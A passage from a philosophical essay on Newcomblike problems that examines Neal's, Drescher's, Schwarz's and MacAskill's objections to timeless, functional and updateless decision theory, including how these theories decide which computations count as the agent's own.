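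Arif Ahmed and Ellery Eells have both rejected this version of the lesion. Ahmed calls it absurd, because a lesion that worked through decision rules could not explain why people who have never heard of the correlation also smoke more when they have the lesion. Neal replies that we can stipulate that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells objected that rational agents all use the correct rule, so a lesion could not affect which rule they follow. Neal answers that people who are trying hard to be rational have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be making a mistake. His answer seems right, since the argument needs only agents who may be wrong about decision theory.

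A timeless agent smokes in this version too. It takes its own starting state as given, including the rule it uses, and its output doesn't affect what caused that state.

Next comes what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. It estimates the share of a population that would one-box, and fills every box if the share is above half and none if it is below. Participants learn from a source they trust that the share is either *R* or 1 − *R*, but not which. Suppose a participant finds the two equally likely and considers herself typical. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her box is full if she one-boxes is:

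*p*₁ = 0.5*R* / (0.5*R* + 0.5(1 − *R*)) = *R*

By the same reasoning, *p*₂ = 1 − *R*. If *R* is 0.8, an evidential agent calculates a box difference of 0.6 and expects $800,000 from one-boxing and $201,000 from two-boxing. But the payoffs within each possible population are:

| Share who one-box | Opaque boxes | Each one-boxer receives | Each two-boxer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | All full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
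| 20% | All empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers in both rows. The usual objection to two-boxers, that they end up poorer, doesn't apply here because if one person gets the million, everyone does. One-boxers expect to be rich only because each of them takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority did.

An evidential agent can reply that it doesn't know which population it belongs to, and that its averages cover both. That is true, but the reply gives up the most persuasive argument for one-boxing, which was that we could see one-boxers leaving the room with more money.

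The same figures could come from shared reasoning. Suppose, going beyond Neal's example, that 60% of the population run the agent's computation and the rest split evenly between the two choices. If the computation outputs one-boxing, 80% of people one-box, and if it outputs two-boxing, 20% do. These statistics match the table, but the box difference is now 1 for a timeless or updateless agent. Two-boxers are still $1,000 richer than one-boxers in each population, but nobody who runs the shared computation can two-box in the population where most people one-box. If the figures come instead from climate, schooling and genes, the difference for a timeless agent is 0. Neal lists causes like these when he asks why the people of Toronto might tend to choose alike, and his comparison with the lesion is convincing for them.

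### Prediction from categories of people

In his last step, Neal returns to individual predictions. His predictor sorts people by ordinary attributes, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Those four attributes give 16 categories. To learn how often people in each category one-box, the predictor stages games with faked evidence of its accuracy and repeats them until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. This would be expensive and dishonest, but would require no new technology.

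In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of people in the first category and for everyone in the second, it correctly predicts 77% of each group. An evidential agent who knows only the 77% figure calculates a box difference of 0.54 and one-boxes.

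Neal argues that this agent should take both boxes because two-boxing is better whatever explains the predictions' success. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps their opinions about Newcomb's problem. A participant can't tell which of these differences the predictor relies on, or how they affect her own choice. But Neal thinks that if she knew all the details, it would be as clear that she should take both boxes as it is that she should smoke. Since this holds for each possible set of causes, it should also hold when she doesn't know which set is the true one.

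Ahmed has replied to a similar argument by John Pollock about a single gene. The agent's choice is evidence about the box only until the agent learns which gene it has. In Ahmed's view, the agent faces different problems before and after learning this, so an act can be rational in one and irrational in the other. Assuming otherwise would beg the question against evidential decision theory.

To test that reply, Neal asks whether someone in the decision-rule version of the smoking lesion should pay to find out whether she has the lesion. She will smoke whatever she learns, so a causal agent won't pay. Neal thinks an evidential agent would, which he finds clearly irrational. Whether she would depends on what paying indicates about the lesion. Take the figures above and suppose that half the population has the lesion. If paying is as good a sign as abstaining that she doesn't have it, an evidential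 agent who pays expects $893,000 minus the fee, so she should pay anything under $1,000. If paying indicates nothing, she expects about $501,000 minus the fee, compared with $892,000 if she abstains without finding out, so she should refuse the information even if it is free. Neal describes only the first result, though both are unattractive.

Neal's argument depends heavily on the claim that full knowledge of the causes would remove the link between the choice and the box. That is true of the lesion, since an agent that knows whether it has the lesion learns nothing more from smoking. But with a shared computation, an agent can know that exactly five of the nine run its computation, and every detail of how they came to do so, and its choice will still settle whether the box is full. Only knowing the computation's output would remove the link, and the agent doesn't know that until it has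 decided. His case against one-boxing is therefore strong for forecasts based on background traits and much weaker when enough of the group reason exactly as the agent does.

Neal suspects that people one-box in these problems because they cannot picture the many causes involved. He relies on an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. After a series of prisoner's dilemmas, 40 participants heard that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. They also heard that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. Of the 40 participants, 65% then took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", because in the prisoner's dilemmas some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move but defected when they knew it, whichever move it was.

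The program did not exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people would choose for a million dollars. We also cannot conclude that the one-boxers were wrong, because an agent following evidential decision theory would behave the same way, for an explicit reason.

### How knowledge weakens the correlation

A group forecast gives an evidential agent a reason to one-box only while she doesn't know certain facts, such as how her group usually chooses. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates have just jeered at someone for taking only one box. She can infer that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, that Cassandra knows this and that the opaque box is empty. Her choice adds nothing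 to that evidence, so an evidential agent in her place would also take both boxes.

More often, people know only that they are unusual in some way. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right about 70% of people overall, and the agent knows it has a private characteristic that only a fifth of them share. Whichever choice the agent makes, the probability it assigns to the predictor being right about it falls to 56%. Knowing how it differs from the group weakens the correlation, and the evidential box difference falls from 0.40 to 0.12. That is still far above the threshold, which is low because the payoff ratio is a thousand to one.

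Knowledge of how the group has behaved in the past can remove the reason altogether. Neal applies his analysis to a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with the amounts from Newcomb's problem. Suppose Alice's knowledge of people like herself and Sue is equivalent to having seen *n* of them make this choice, half cooperating and half defecting. Cooperating then raises her probability that Sue cooperates, compared with defecting, by:

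1 / (*n* + 1)

After 10 cases the increase is about 0.09, and after 1,000 it is just under 0.001. An evidential agent therefore cooperates if it has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases and defects if it has seen more, although nothing about Sue has changed. If Sue runs Alice's computation, however, past cases don't weaken the link.

Oesterheld accepts that knowledge has this effect but draws a different lesson, that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He uses a donation game in which 20 people each choose whether to give $2 to every other player or take $5 for themselves. If they all give, each receives $38, and if they all take, each receives $5. A player who believes that the others think as she does has a reason to give. But suppose a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells her that only one of the other 19 will give. She now expects $2 from giving and $7 from taking, and she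 can no longer infer anything about the others' choices from her own.

The postal worker tells every player something similar, and they all respond in the same way, so their responses make the prediction true. Each player would benefit from being the only one to hear the prediction, but the group would be better off if nobody heard it. Oesterheld's updateless remedy is for a player to act as she would have committed herself to act before hearing the prediction, which means giving regardless of what the postal worker says. If the other players reason the same way, they have less reason to expect bad news.

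Neal and Oesterheld agree that more information can break the correlation. Neal concludes that the correlation was never a reason to act, since an agent that understood where it came from would ignore it. Oesterheld concludes that the agent should protect itself from the information. Which conclusion is better depends on how the players are connected. In the donation game, the others take the money because they all reason the same way about the news, so a policy of ignoring the news changes what all of them do. In Neal's town, the predictor relies on church membership or reading habits, and a policy of ignoring such facts does not change who went to which church. An updateless agent should therefore ignore the postal worker but need not ignore what it learns about the town.

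Oesterheld also holds that acting for a particular reason gives an agent no evidence about what people who don't share that reason will do. Someone who gives in the donation game because similar reasoners should cooperate learns nothing about 19 players who reject that idea. By this standard, people of the agent's age and profession don't count towards *k* in the nine-person example unless the same argument would persuade them.

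Weak correlations can still matter if there are enough people and each one's choice counts separately. Oesterheld notes that if giving makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to give, the expected number of givers rises by 10 million. Under a majority rule, however, extra one-boxers make no difference unless they push the group past the threshold.

In Neal's voting example, the people who share the agent's reasoning are mostly her opponents. A selfish voter supports the liberal candidate in a large election. She is also conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence about what other conscientious people will do, but not about what anyone else will do. Her voting would therefore be evidence that the conservative will do better, so an evidential agent stays at home even if voting takes no time or effort. Neal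 finds this reasoning bizarre. But if the conscientious voters on both sides decide whether to vote by the same computation, a timeless agent would stay at home too, because the output that makes her vote also makes a larger number of her opponents vote.

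## Which computations count as the agent's own

In the ten-person example and the case of the conscientious voters, we assumed that we know who runs the agent's computation. Timeless decision theory (TDT) can't recommend anything without this information, and critics complain that it provides no way to get it. Exact copies don't raise this problem, since everyone agrees that an agent and its exact copy run the same computation. For agents that are only similar, the answer depends on what it means for one computation to depend on another.

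### Dependence as inference

A timeless agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its own computation, and it treats the outputs of all dependent computations as changing too. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), the AI researcher Gary Drescher reports asking Yudkowsky what makes a computation dependent. The agent's computation, C, takes everything the agent has observed as input and returns an act. Yudkowsky answered that another computation, D, depends on C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. In the simplest case, we can infer D's exact output from each output of C that we have not yet ruled out. In less clear cases, he suggested, the theory might have to use probabilities.

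This definition does not require physical similarity, so two programs written in different languages depend on each other if we can prove that they always give the same output. But the definition makes dependence relative to what we know, because someone who has already worked out D's output learns nothing more about it by supposing an output for C.

Dependence in this sense also has no built-in direction. Yudkowsky contrasts it with an earthquake that sets off a burglar alarm. We can infer either event from the other, but only the earthquake is a cause. In classical logic, "if A then B" means the same as "if not B then not A", so the implication doesn't identify either fact as controlling the other. Drescher built a decision problem around this lack of direction.

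### A digit of pi behind the million

Drescher starts from a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An infallible simulator, D, determines whether the agent would one-box on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. The predictor also picks an enormous number *i* at random, and a module, E, checks whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if the agent would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both. The agent learns *i* but cannot compute the digit, so it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero. Then it looks at the large box and sees the million.

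The agent now knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If C outputs one-boxing, D has predicted one-boxing, so the digit is not zero. If C outputs two-boxing, D has predicted two-boxing, so the digit is zero. The agent can infer the exact output of E from either output of C, which makes this Yudkowsky's neatest case of dependence. Under TDT, the agent therefore treats the digit as changing with its choice.

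On this reasoning the box stays full either way, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The extra $1,000 alone is enough to make the agent take both boxes. Drescher adds a more absurd motive by supposing that the agent strongly wants the digit to be zero. The agent then two-boxes to make it zero, although nobody can choose the digits of pi.

The two policies look very different before the agent sees the box. If we assume that it takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, the payoffs are:

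| Response to a full box | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | Box empty, $1,000 | Box full, $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| **Two-box** | Box full, $1,001,000 | Box empty, $1,000 | $101,000 |

Wei Dai wrote the problem as a program with these payoffs and added a $1 billion bonus if the digit is zero, to represent the agent's wish. The digit is zero one time in ten under both policies, so the bonus adds an expected $100 million to each and does not affect the comparison. The timeless agent instead credits the whole billion to two-boxing.

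We can also see the mistake by imagining many trials, each with its own agent and digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, but 90% of the one-boxers find the million and only 10% of the two-boxers do. One participant in the discussion was not persuaded. Every two-boxer who sees the million has a zero digit, and he asked why he couldn't choose to be one of them. Someone replied that he couldn't if two-boxing would have left the box empty, which is the old disagreement about transparent boxes.

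A causal decision theorist would also take both boxes here, for the ordinary reason that the million is already in plain view. The problem for TDT is therefore less its choice than the belief behind it. Drescher's case also shows that TDT has difficulties besides vagueness, since Yudkowsky's definition, read literally, gives a definite but wrong answer about the digit.

### Yudkowsky's repairs and Drescher's replies

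Yudkowsky agreed that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory and proposed two ways to finish it. One was to build a complete graph of mathematics, with arrows showing which facts make others true. The agent could then change the output of C and see that the digit of pi is not downstream of it.

Drescher doubted that such a graph makes sense. If its arrows represent logical inference, the original problem returns, since the inference from C to the digit is valid. If they represent something else, someone has to explain what that is and why the arrows never form a cycle. Drescher also pointed out that a method for finding the consequences of mathematical suppositions would make the rest of TDT unnecessary, because the agent could simply ask whether there would be a million in the box if C's output were one-boxing. Dai later also asked why TDT needs its extra machinery, and said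 he still did not really understand Yudkowsky's answer.

Yudkowsky preferred his other proposal, which separates what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what it learns by looking. The agent knows that exactly one condition holds only because it has seen a full box. It should therefore draw the box as a physical effect of both D and E:

C → D → contents of the box ← E

If the agent now changes C, the change affects D and then the box, but it does not pass backwards along the arrow from E. The digit stays the same, so two-boxing no longer seems to alter it.

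Drescher replied by asking whether we learn that a conjecture is true by mathematics or by looking at a screen when a theorem-proving machine reports it. He assumed that Yudkowsky would want to call it mathematics, since a timeless agent that could not use such results would make even worse mistakes. But then the predictor could simulate the whole universe from its initial conditions, prove that the large box ends up full and tell the agent so. If the agent kept its eyes shut and relied on that proof, it would learn the same fact by what now counts as mathematical reasoning, and the digit would again seem to depend on its choice.

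Yudkowsky then suggested a rule that once some process has computed C's output, the agent should draw a boundary around the result and treat everything that follows as an ordinary physical effect. For C to control something else, the link between them must come from a source "that doesn't involve anyone already computing" C's output. Yudkowsky noted that without such a rule, an agent could link its decision to the weather or the price of fish by learning that exactly one of two statements is true.

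This rule gives the right result for the digit, but Drescher thought it was circular, because the arrows are supposed to follow from facts about dependence and so can't also define dependence. He added that working the idea out would amount to solving the general problem of which facts to hold fixed when we imagine a different choice. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc and hoped it would turn out to be a special case of something more elegant.

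Another participant proposed a simpler rule, which bans reasoning from one mathematical fact to another through a physical fact. This works for Drescher's problem, but someone else replied that it would fail in a slightly messier game where the agent needs physical evidence of a computation's output to tell which act is best.

Some puzzles of this kind have no good answer under any theory. In one from Yudkowsky, an agent must pick red or green and is told that a simulation of it, given the same message, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour the agent picks, it infers that the other was right. Drescher regards the two options as equally bad, so the agent may as well toss a coin. Yudkowsky worries that the agent's opinion about the right colour changes with every option it considers, even though the right colour should be a fixed fact.

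### An agent who is said to choose alike

Yudkowsky found that his boundary rule also matters in a prisoner's dilemma with an unknown partner. Omega, the honest predictor from counterfactual mugging, says that agent X makes the same choice as the agent. X might be a copy of the agent, or it might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, in which case X's move is to take the $1,000 whatever anyone else decides.

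The argument for cooperating is that Omega has said the two players' choices match, which leaves only two outcomes. The agent gets $1,000,000 if both players decline the thousand and $1,000 if both take it. One participant held that it does not matter why the choices match, once we know that they do. If Omega had instead said that the choices differ, the same reasoning would favour taking the thousand, since the agent would then get $1,001,000 rather than nothing.

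Yudkowsky answers that the paper would still read "Defect" if the agent cooperated. Another participant compared the case to Omega telling someone that their answer will match a certain digit of pi. The report may be true, but it doesn't give anyone control over the digit.

Under the boundary rule, whether the agent may treat X's choice as depending on its own depends on how Omega knows that the two will match. If Omega ran both players and compared the results, each player influenced the comparison separately, and the match gives the agent no control over X. If Omega examined the two programs and proved that they must agree, without working out what either would do, the agent may treat X's choice as depending on its own. The literal definition lets the agent infer X's exact choice in either case, so an agent that uses it cooperates with any player that Omega says will make the same choice.

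Some defenders of cooperation thought that cooperating could not leave the agent worse off, even against the paper. If the agent would cooperate on hearing the report, Omega, being honest, would never report a match with a paper that reads "Defect". A calculation supports this. Suppose that Omega reports a match only if the agent's response to the report would match X, and that an agent who hears nothing takes the thousand.

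| What X is | Agent declines on hearing the report | Agent takes on hearing the report |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy** | Report, $1,000,000 | Report, $1,000 |
| **Paper reading "Defect"** | No report, $1,000 | Report, $1,000 |
| **Paper reading "Cooperate"** | Report, $1,000,000 | No report, $1,001,000 |

Declining gains $999,000 against a copy, loses $1,000 against a paper marked "Cooperate", and makes no difference against one marked "Defect". Declining is the better policy unless X is at least 999 times as likely to be a "Cooperate" paper as a copy.

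These figures compare policies before Omega speaks. An agent that takes the report as settled and knows that X is a paper reading "Defect" will see no reason to decline. One participant warned that cooperating in that situation means choosing not to exist over a modest payment, which is not obviously a neutral trade. Others thought this was confused, because imagined versions of an agent lose nothing by being imaginary. A timeless agent's choice here depends on which definition of dependence it uses, and Yudkowsky never settled on one.

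### How far one choice extends

The other process in these examples is clearly a simulator, a digit of pi or a piece of paper, but people are harder to classify. One critic on LessWrong compared TDT to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will to be universal laws, and asked how universal the law is supposed to be.

The critic's example is an employer who feels uncomfortable around Catholics and would rather not hire them. The employer might see the choice as arranging one small workplace, as deciding for everyone who shares that dislike, or as deciding for everyone who turns applicants away because of their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Under the second description, the choice would bring about a world where nobody hires Catholics and they starve. The critic saw no rational argument for choosing one description over the others. Someone sympathetic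 to TDT conceded the point in reply. TDT provides a way to write down that one decision depends on another, but it doesn't include a way to work out which decisions do.

Schwarz raises a related difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, an agent considers what would follow if the theory itself recommended each act. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a causal agent in his position.

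If the man assigns probability *g* to his father's choice having depended on the same function, FDT recommends having children whenever *g* times the value he places on existing is greater than the disvalue he places on the misery. If he values existing highly, even a small *g* is enough.

A defender of TDT might reply that the father ran a different computation, since Yudkowsky counts inputs as part of a computation, and the father had different memories and lived at a different time. But on this strict reading, almost no one except an exact copy runs the agent's computation, so TDT gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a like-minded stranger. A looser reading that includes the stranger may also include the father. TDT does not specify how similar two computations must be to count as the same.

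Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines a different recommendation for P may hold the recommendation for P′ fixed. If not, the agent will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. The employer's case raises the same question, since a decision about one applicant might carry over to applicants of another kind.

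Mathematics gives little help in answering such questions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that there isn't one. Schwarz points out that if FDT's suppositions worked like this, anything would follow from a false one. For example, the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this only while the agent can't prove what its own output will be.

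Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't make the less extreme supposition that it is the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem. Such agents could exist, so the supposition is not impossible. But the man can't infer anything about his father from it unless we specify whether the father is the same kind of agent.

### Which algorithm a process runs

In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill made a more basic objection. He argued that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, because that depends on how we interpret the process. Suppose a predictor's machine shows a green light for every agent who would take one box and a red light for everyone else. The machine's wiring doesn't determine what green means. If it means one-boxing, the machine repeats the agent's answer in another notation, but if it means two-boxing, the machine runs an algorithm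 that always gives the opposite answer.

Differences of notation cause few problems for TDT. The agent can suppose that its output is one-boxing, infer that the light is green, and follow the wires from the light to the box. It reaches the same result whatever it calls the machine's algorithm, because Yudkowsky's definition depends only on what the agent can infer.

MacAskill's objection is stronger against processes that agree with the agent on one problem and differ on others. A piece of paper with "Defect" written on it agrees with every agent who defects. We could describe the paper as a simple computation with one fixed output, but the agent's computation also has only one output once its inputs are fixed. We could rule out the paper by saying that it would still have had "Defect" written on it if the agent had cooperated, whereas a copy would have cooperated too, but a definition of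 dependence is supposed to supply that distinction.

Drescher's and MacAskill's objections are hard for the defender to answer at the same time. If dependence is a matter of inference, nobody has to decide which algorithm a process really runs, but the agent then seems to control the digits of pi. Requiring the other process to run the agent's algorithm avoids that result, but then someone has to say which processes run it.

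### The fragment that decides

Soares answers part of this problem by distinguishing the whole person, including their memories and passing moods, from their decision algorithm, a much smaller part that many other people may share. This develops his point about Omicron, the predictor who can foresee whether someone will one-box but not what they will draw.

Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which is worth less but which either can catch alone. Suppose Soares and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both recognise that they are in one. Each compares the payoffs, thinks briefly about what the other will do and comes to the same conclusion. On Soares's account, one short calculation controls both men, and neither controls the other.

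He also describes a test for how much two people share. Suppose each of them has to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and they receive a bonus if the pictures are identical. They would probably fail, because each drawing depends on countless details of the person's mind that the other doesn't share. They match in the stag hunt because those details don't affect their choices in that game.

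This makes the strict reading of TDT more useful. The fragment's inputs are the payoffs and a few beliefs about the other player, so two strangers with different memories can run the same fragment on the same inputs. It also suggests a partial reply to Schwarz, since a decision about having children normally draws on much of a person's life and is unlikely to match their father's. But Schwarz stipulates that the father faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so the reply shows only that such cases are rare, and FDT's verdict on this one doesn't change.

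Soares concedes that the fragment is not always easy to separate from the person. Temperament or the last argument they heard may sway someone still torn between rival decision theories, and the choice then depends on much more of the person. Most people new to Newcomb's problem are probably in this position. In the ten-person example, we should therefore expect fewer of the nine to match an undecided agent than to match one who has long followed a fixed rule.

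Soares also does not say how to determine what belongs to the fragment. Two people might both one-box because they compare expected payoffs, though one first checks whether the predictor could be cheating. They share the comparison but not the check, so which of these we count as the deciding part could affect whether their choices depend on each other. Carlsmith found Soares's way of talking coherent, but expected disputes about it to soon become disputes about the best way to use words.

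### Unknown facts and unsettled boundaries

If an agent doesn't know whether the predictor ran its program or someone else's, the agent is uncertain about a fact, so it can average over the possibilities.

Soares uses this kind of averaging to answer the complaint that real predictors are never perfect. He suggests splitting any problem into two cases, one where the predictor is accurate and one where it is not. He says that all the main decision theories agree on how to combine the cases, so they can disagree only about what to do if the predictor is accurate. He has sketched a proof of this but not checked it carefully.

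The split is safe only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which case it is in. This condition fails for the predictor who fills the box for everyone, because that predictor is right about one-boxers and wrong about two-boxers. The box is full whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. But if we fix the probability of accuracy at 99% and average, one-boxing appears to be worth $990,000 and two-boxing only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent should instead split the problem by how the predictor works, and then ask again whether the predictor's method repeats the agent's own computation.

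Averaging helps much less when the agent knows all the facts and only the boundary is unclear. In the ten-person example, an agent that is sure of one matching person should one-box if its credence in a second is above about 19%. If the agent doubts whether someone copied a program correctly onto the second person's computer, it can look for evidence, and its credence can be well or badly founded. But suppose the second person considers the same arguments as the agent in a different order and gives one of them slightly more weight. The agent may know every detail and still have no reason to prefer a credence of 10% to one of 30%. Two agents with those credences would act differently, though neither would be mistaken about the world.

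A defender of TDT could drop the boundary and treat dependence as a matter of degree, as Yudkowsky's remark about falling back on probabilities suggests. One measure might be how much supposing a given output for C changes the probability of a given output for D. But in the version of the smoking lesion problem where the lesion affects which decision rule people use, supposing that someone decides to smoke also changes the probability that they have the lesion. If every such change counts as dependence, a timeless agent will abstain from smoking, as a simple evidential agent does, and TDT loses one of its main advantages over evidential decision theory. If only some changes count, TDT again needs a rule for deciding which ones.

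TDT is too vague only where deciding a borderline case differently would change the agent's choice, as with the second matching person in the ten-person example. Because the break-even value is low, many disputes about borderline cases don't affect what the agent should do.

### What the formal versions leave to the modeller

Later authors have stated TDT more exactly. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, presents evidential, causal and timeless decision theory as three ways of using the same causal graph. All three calculate expected utility by the same formula and differ only in what they do to the graph beforehand:

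| Theory | Change to the graph before calculating |
|---|---|
| Evidential | None |
| Causal | Cut the arrows into the agent's act |
| Timeless | Add a node for the agent's algorithm, draw arrows from it to every node that represents the same algorithm, and cut any arrows into the new node |

This means that two people who start with the same graph and agree about which nodes represent the agent's algorithm will calculate the same expected payoffs.

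Timeless decision theory doesn't specify which nodes in a causal graph represent the agent's algorithm. Altair writes that an agent must be able to identify the parts of the graph that stand for itself, but treats this as a separate ability and does not describe it in the paper. MacDermott and colleagues (2023) add a node to their graphs for the rule behind each decision, so a modeller can show one agent's rule depending on another's, but the modeller still decides which rules to connect.

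An earlier attempt on LessWrong avoided having to judge how alike two agents are by letting two programs read each other's source code. Each program tries to prove that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it succeeds. Their code need not be similar. But a critic objected that this requires first dividing the world into the agent, the other agents and "dumb matter", and that the world does not divide so cleanly.

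The choice left to the modeller can determine what the agent does, so two modellers can both follow the procedure correctly and get opposite answers. Altair's graph of the prisoner's dilemma includes a node for common causes, such as both players having studied decision theory at college. Suppose the players took the same course and now think about the game in much the same way. One modeller may decide that the course taught them a single algorithm, and draw arrows from that algorithm to both choices. The box difference is then 1, and a timeless agent declines the thousand. Another modeller may decide that the course only made two different algorithms more alike, and leave the course among the common causes. Timeless surgery then cuts the link between the course and the agent's algorithm, so the difference is 0 and the agent takes the thousand.

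## Whether updateless decision theory settles what counts as similar

A timeless agent has to know which computations count as its own before it can draw its graph. Wei Dai has argued that updateless decision theory (UDT) needs no separate test for this. A UDT agent uses a "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would happen if its algorithm returned each possible output. If the estimate is good, it already reflects how closely other people and programs match the agent.

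### A module nobody has built

Dai made this argument in the discussion of *Omega lies*, a LessWrong post about what a predictor tells the agents it simulates. He was comparing UDT with a causal agent that suspects it may be a simulation. The causal agent needs a module that finds its copies in the world, and Dai thought it was unclear how to design one, even in principle. He asked why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction made in some other way does not, and whether a simulation still counts if it is imprecise or disguised by encryption.

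A UDT agent doesn't have to answer these questions with a yes or no. Suppose one of the nine people in the ten-person example reasons somewhat as the agent does. Instead of deciding whether she is a copy, the agent might use its mathematical intuition to assign a 70% probability that she one-boxed if the agent's output is one-boxing, and 20% if it is two-boxing.

One reply was that this is no better than causal decision theory (CDT), because nobody has built a mathematical intuition module either. Dai answered that every agent needs one anyway, because agents often face logical uncertainty, meaning they are unsure about mathematical facts that follow from what they already know. Dai's example is an agent deciding whether to look for a fast method of solving 3-SAT, a computer science problem that may not have one. Without some way to judge its chances, the agent can only decide haphazardly.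 On this view, UDT lacks only the mathematical intuition module, which all agents lack, while a causal agent that looks for its copies also lacks a module for finding them.

Dai's answer is only partly convincing. The 3-SAT agent has to judge whether a statement is true, while a UDT agent has to work out what would follow if its algorithm returned a certain output, and that supposition is false for every output except the one it will actually return. A method for the first task may not be enough for the second. Neither updateless nor timeless decision theory yet has a method for both. If someone found one, a timeless agent could use it too, since Yudkowsky had already suggested that timeless decision theory might have to treat dependence as probabilistic.

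### Acting on what can be proved

One way to make UDT precise is to replace the mathematical intuition with proofs. Vladimir Slepnev worked out such a version with Vladimir Nesov and described it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a program that contains the agent's program, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent also has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. It then follows three steps:

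1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For each action, find a payoff such that the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it receives this payoff". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world program alone that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the system proves only truths, it cannot also prove that one-boxing pays some other amount, such as $42. The two payoffs would contradict each other, so the system would prove that the agent does not one-box. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, and the system would have proved something false. The agent therefore one-boxes on the basis of the correct payoffs.

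This agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. Even if the predictor's code looks quite different from the agent's, the agent finds the right payoffs if the system can prove that the two programs are equivalent. So for exact copies, proofs serve the purpose that Dai intended for the mathematical intuition.

### When the other agent is only similar

Now suppose the predictor runs some other program, B, and fills the opaque box if B one-boxes. The agent's choice depends on what the system can prove about B:

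| What the system can prove | Provable payoff of one-boxing | Provable payoff of two-boxing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B always does what the agent does** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxes |
| **B two-boxes** | $0 | $1,000 | Two-boxes |
| **Neither B's output nor how it relates to the agent's** | None | None | Gives up |

Most people who merely resemble the agent belong in the last row. Someone who considers the same arguments but weighs them a little differently might make the same choice 90% of the time, but step 2 can't use a 90% match.

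We could change the rule so that the agent always chooses something. One commenter suggested counting an action as worth zero if it has no provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that this could work, but was reluctant to call the resulting choices optimal. Here it would make the two options equal. The agent could instead compare the least that each action could pay. The system can prove that two-boxing pays at least $1,000, whereas one-boxing might pay nothing, so this agent would take both boxes, in effect treating a similarity it can't prove as no similarity.

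Even a small, fully specified difference between two programs can be hard to analyse. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, someone proposed a prisoner's dilemma between his agent and an opponent that cooperates only if the system proves that both players make the same move. Slepnev first argued that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect. He reasoned that the system can't rule out that the agent acts on step 1, and so can't prove that the two moves match. He withdrew the argument after another participant noticed that it would also show the system can't prove that the agent's move matches itself, which it obviously can. Further work in the thread made cooperation look more likely, but nobody there proved it.

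A participant who had worked on these models called the case of identical algorithms and identical payoffs trivial. He thought different algorithms were moderately difficult, and for different payoffs he said the group had "no foothold at all". Slepnev admitted that nobody knew how to use the code of a world and the code of an agent to find everything in the world correlated with the agent. This is the general problem of similarity, and replacing intuition with proof doesn't solve it.

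### Valid proofs that mislead the agent

Without step 1, which looks perverse, the agent can go wrong even against an exact copy. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove any claim about the action's payoff, including that it would be terrible.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how this can cost an agent money. The world pays $5 for action 1 and $10 for anything else. The agent has no step 1, and acts on any valid proof it receives that some action is best. A separate program searches for a proof of statement X: "If the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it does anything else it gets at most $5."

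If the program finds a proof of X, the agent takes action 1. X is then true, because its first half is correct and its second half is about an action the agent doesn't take. The program's proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The program therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes $5 when it could have had $10.

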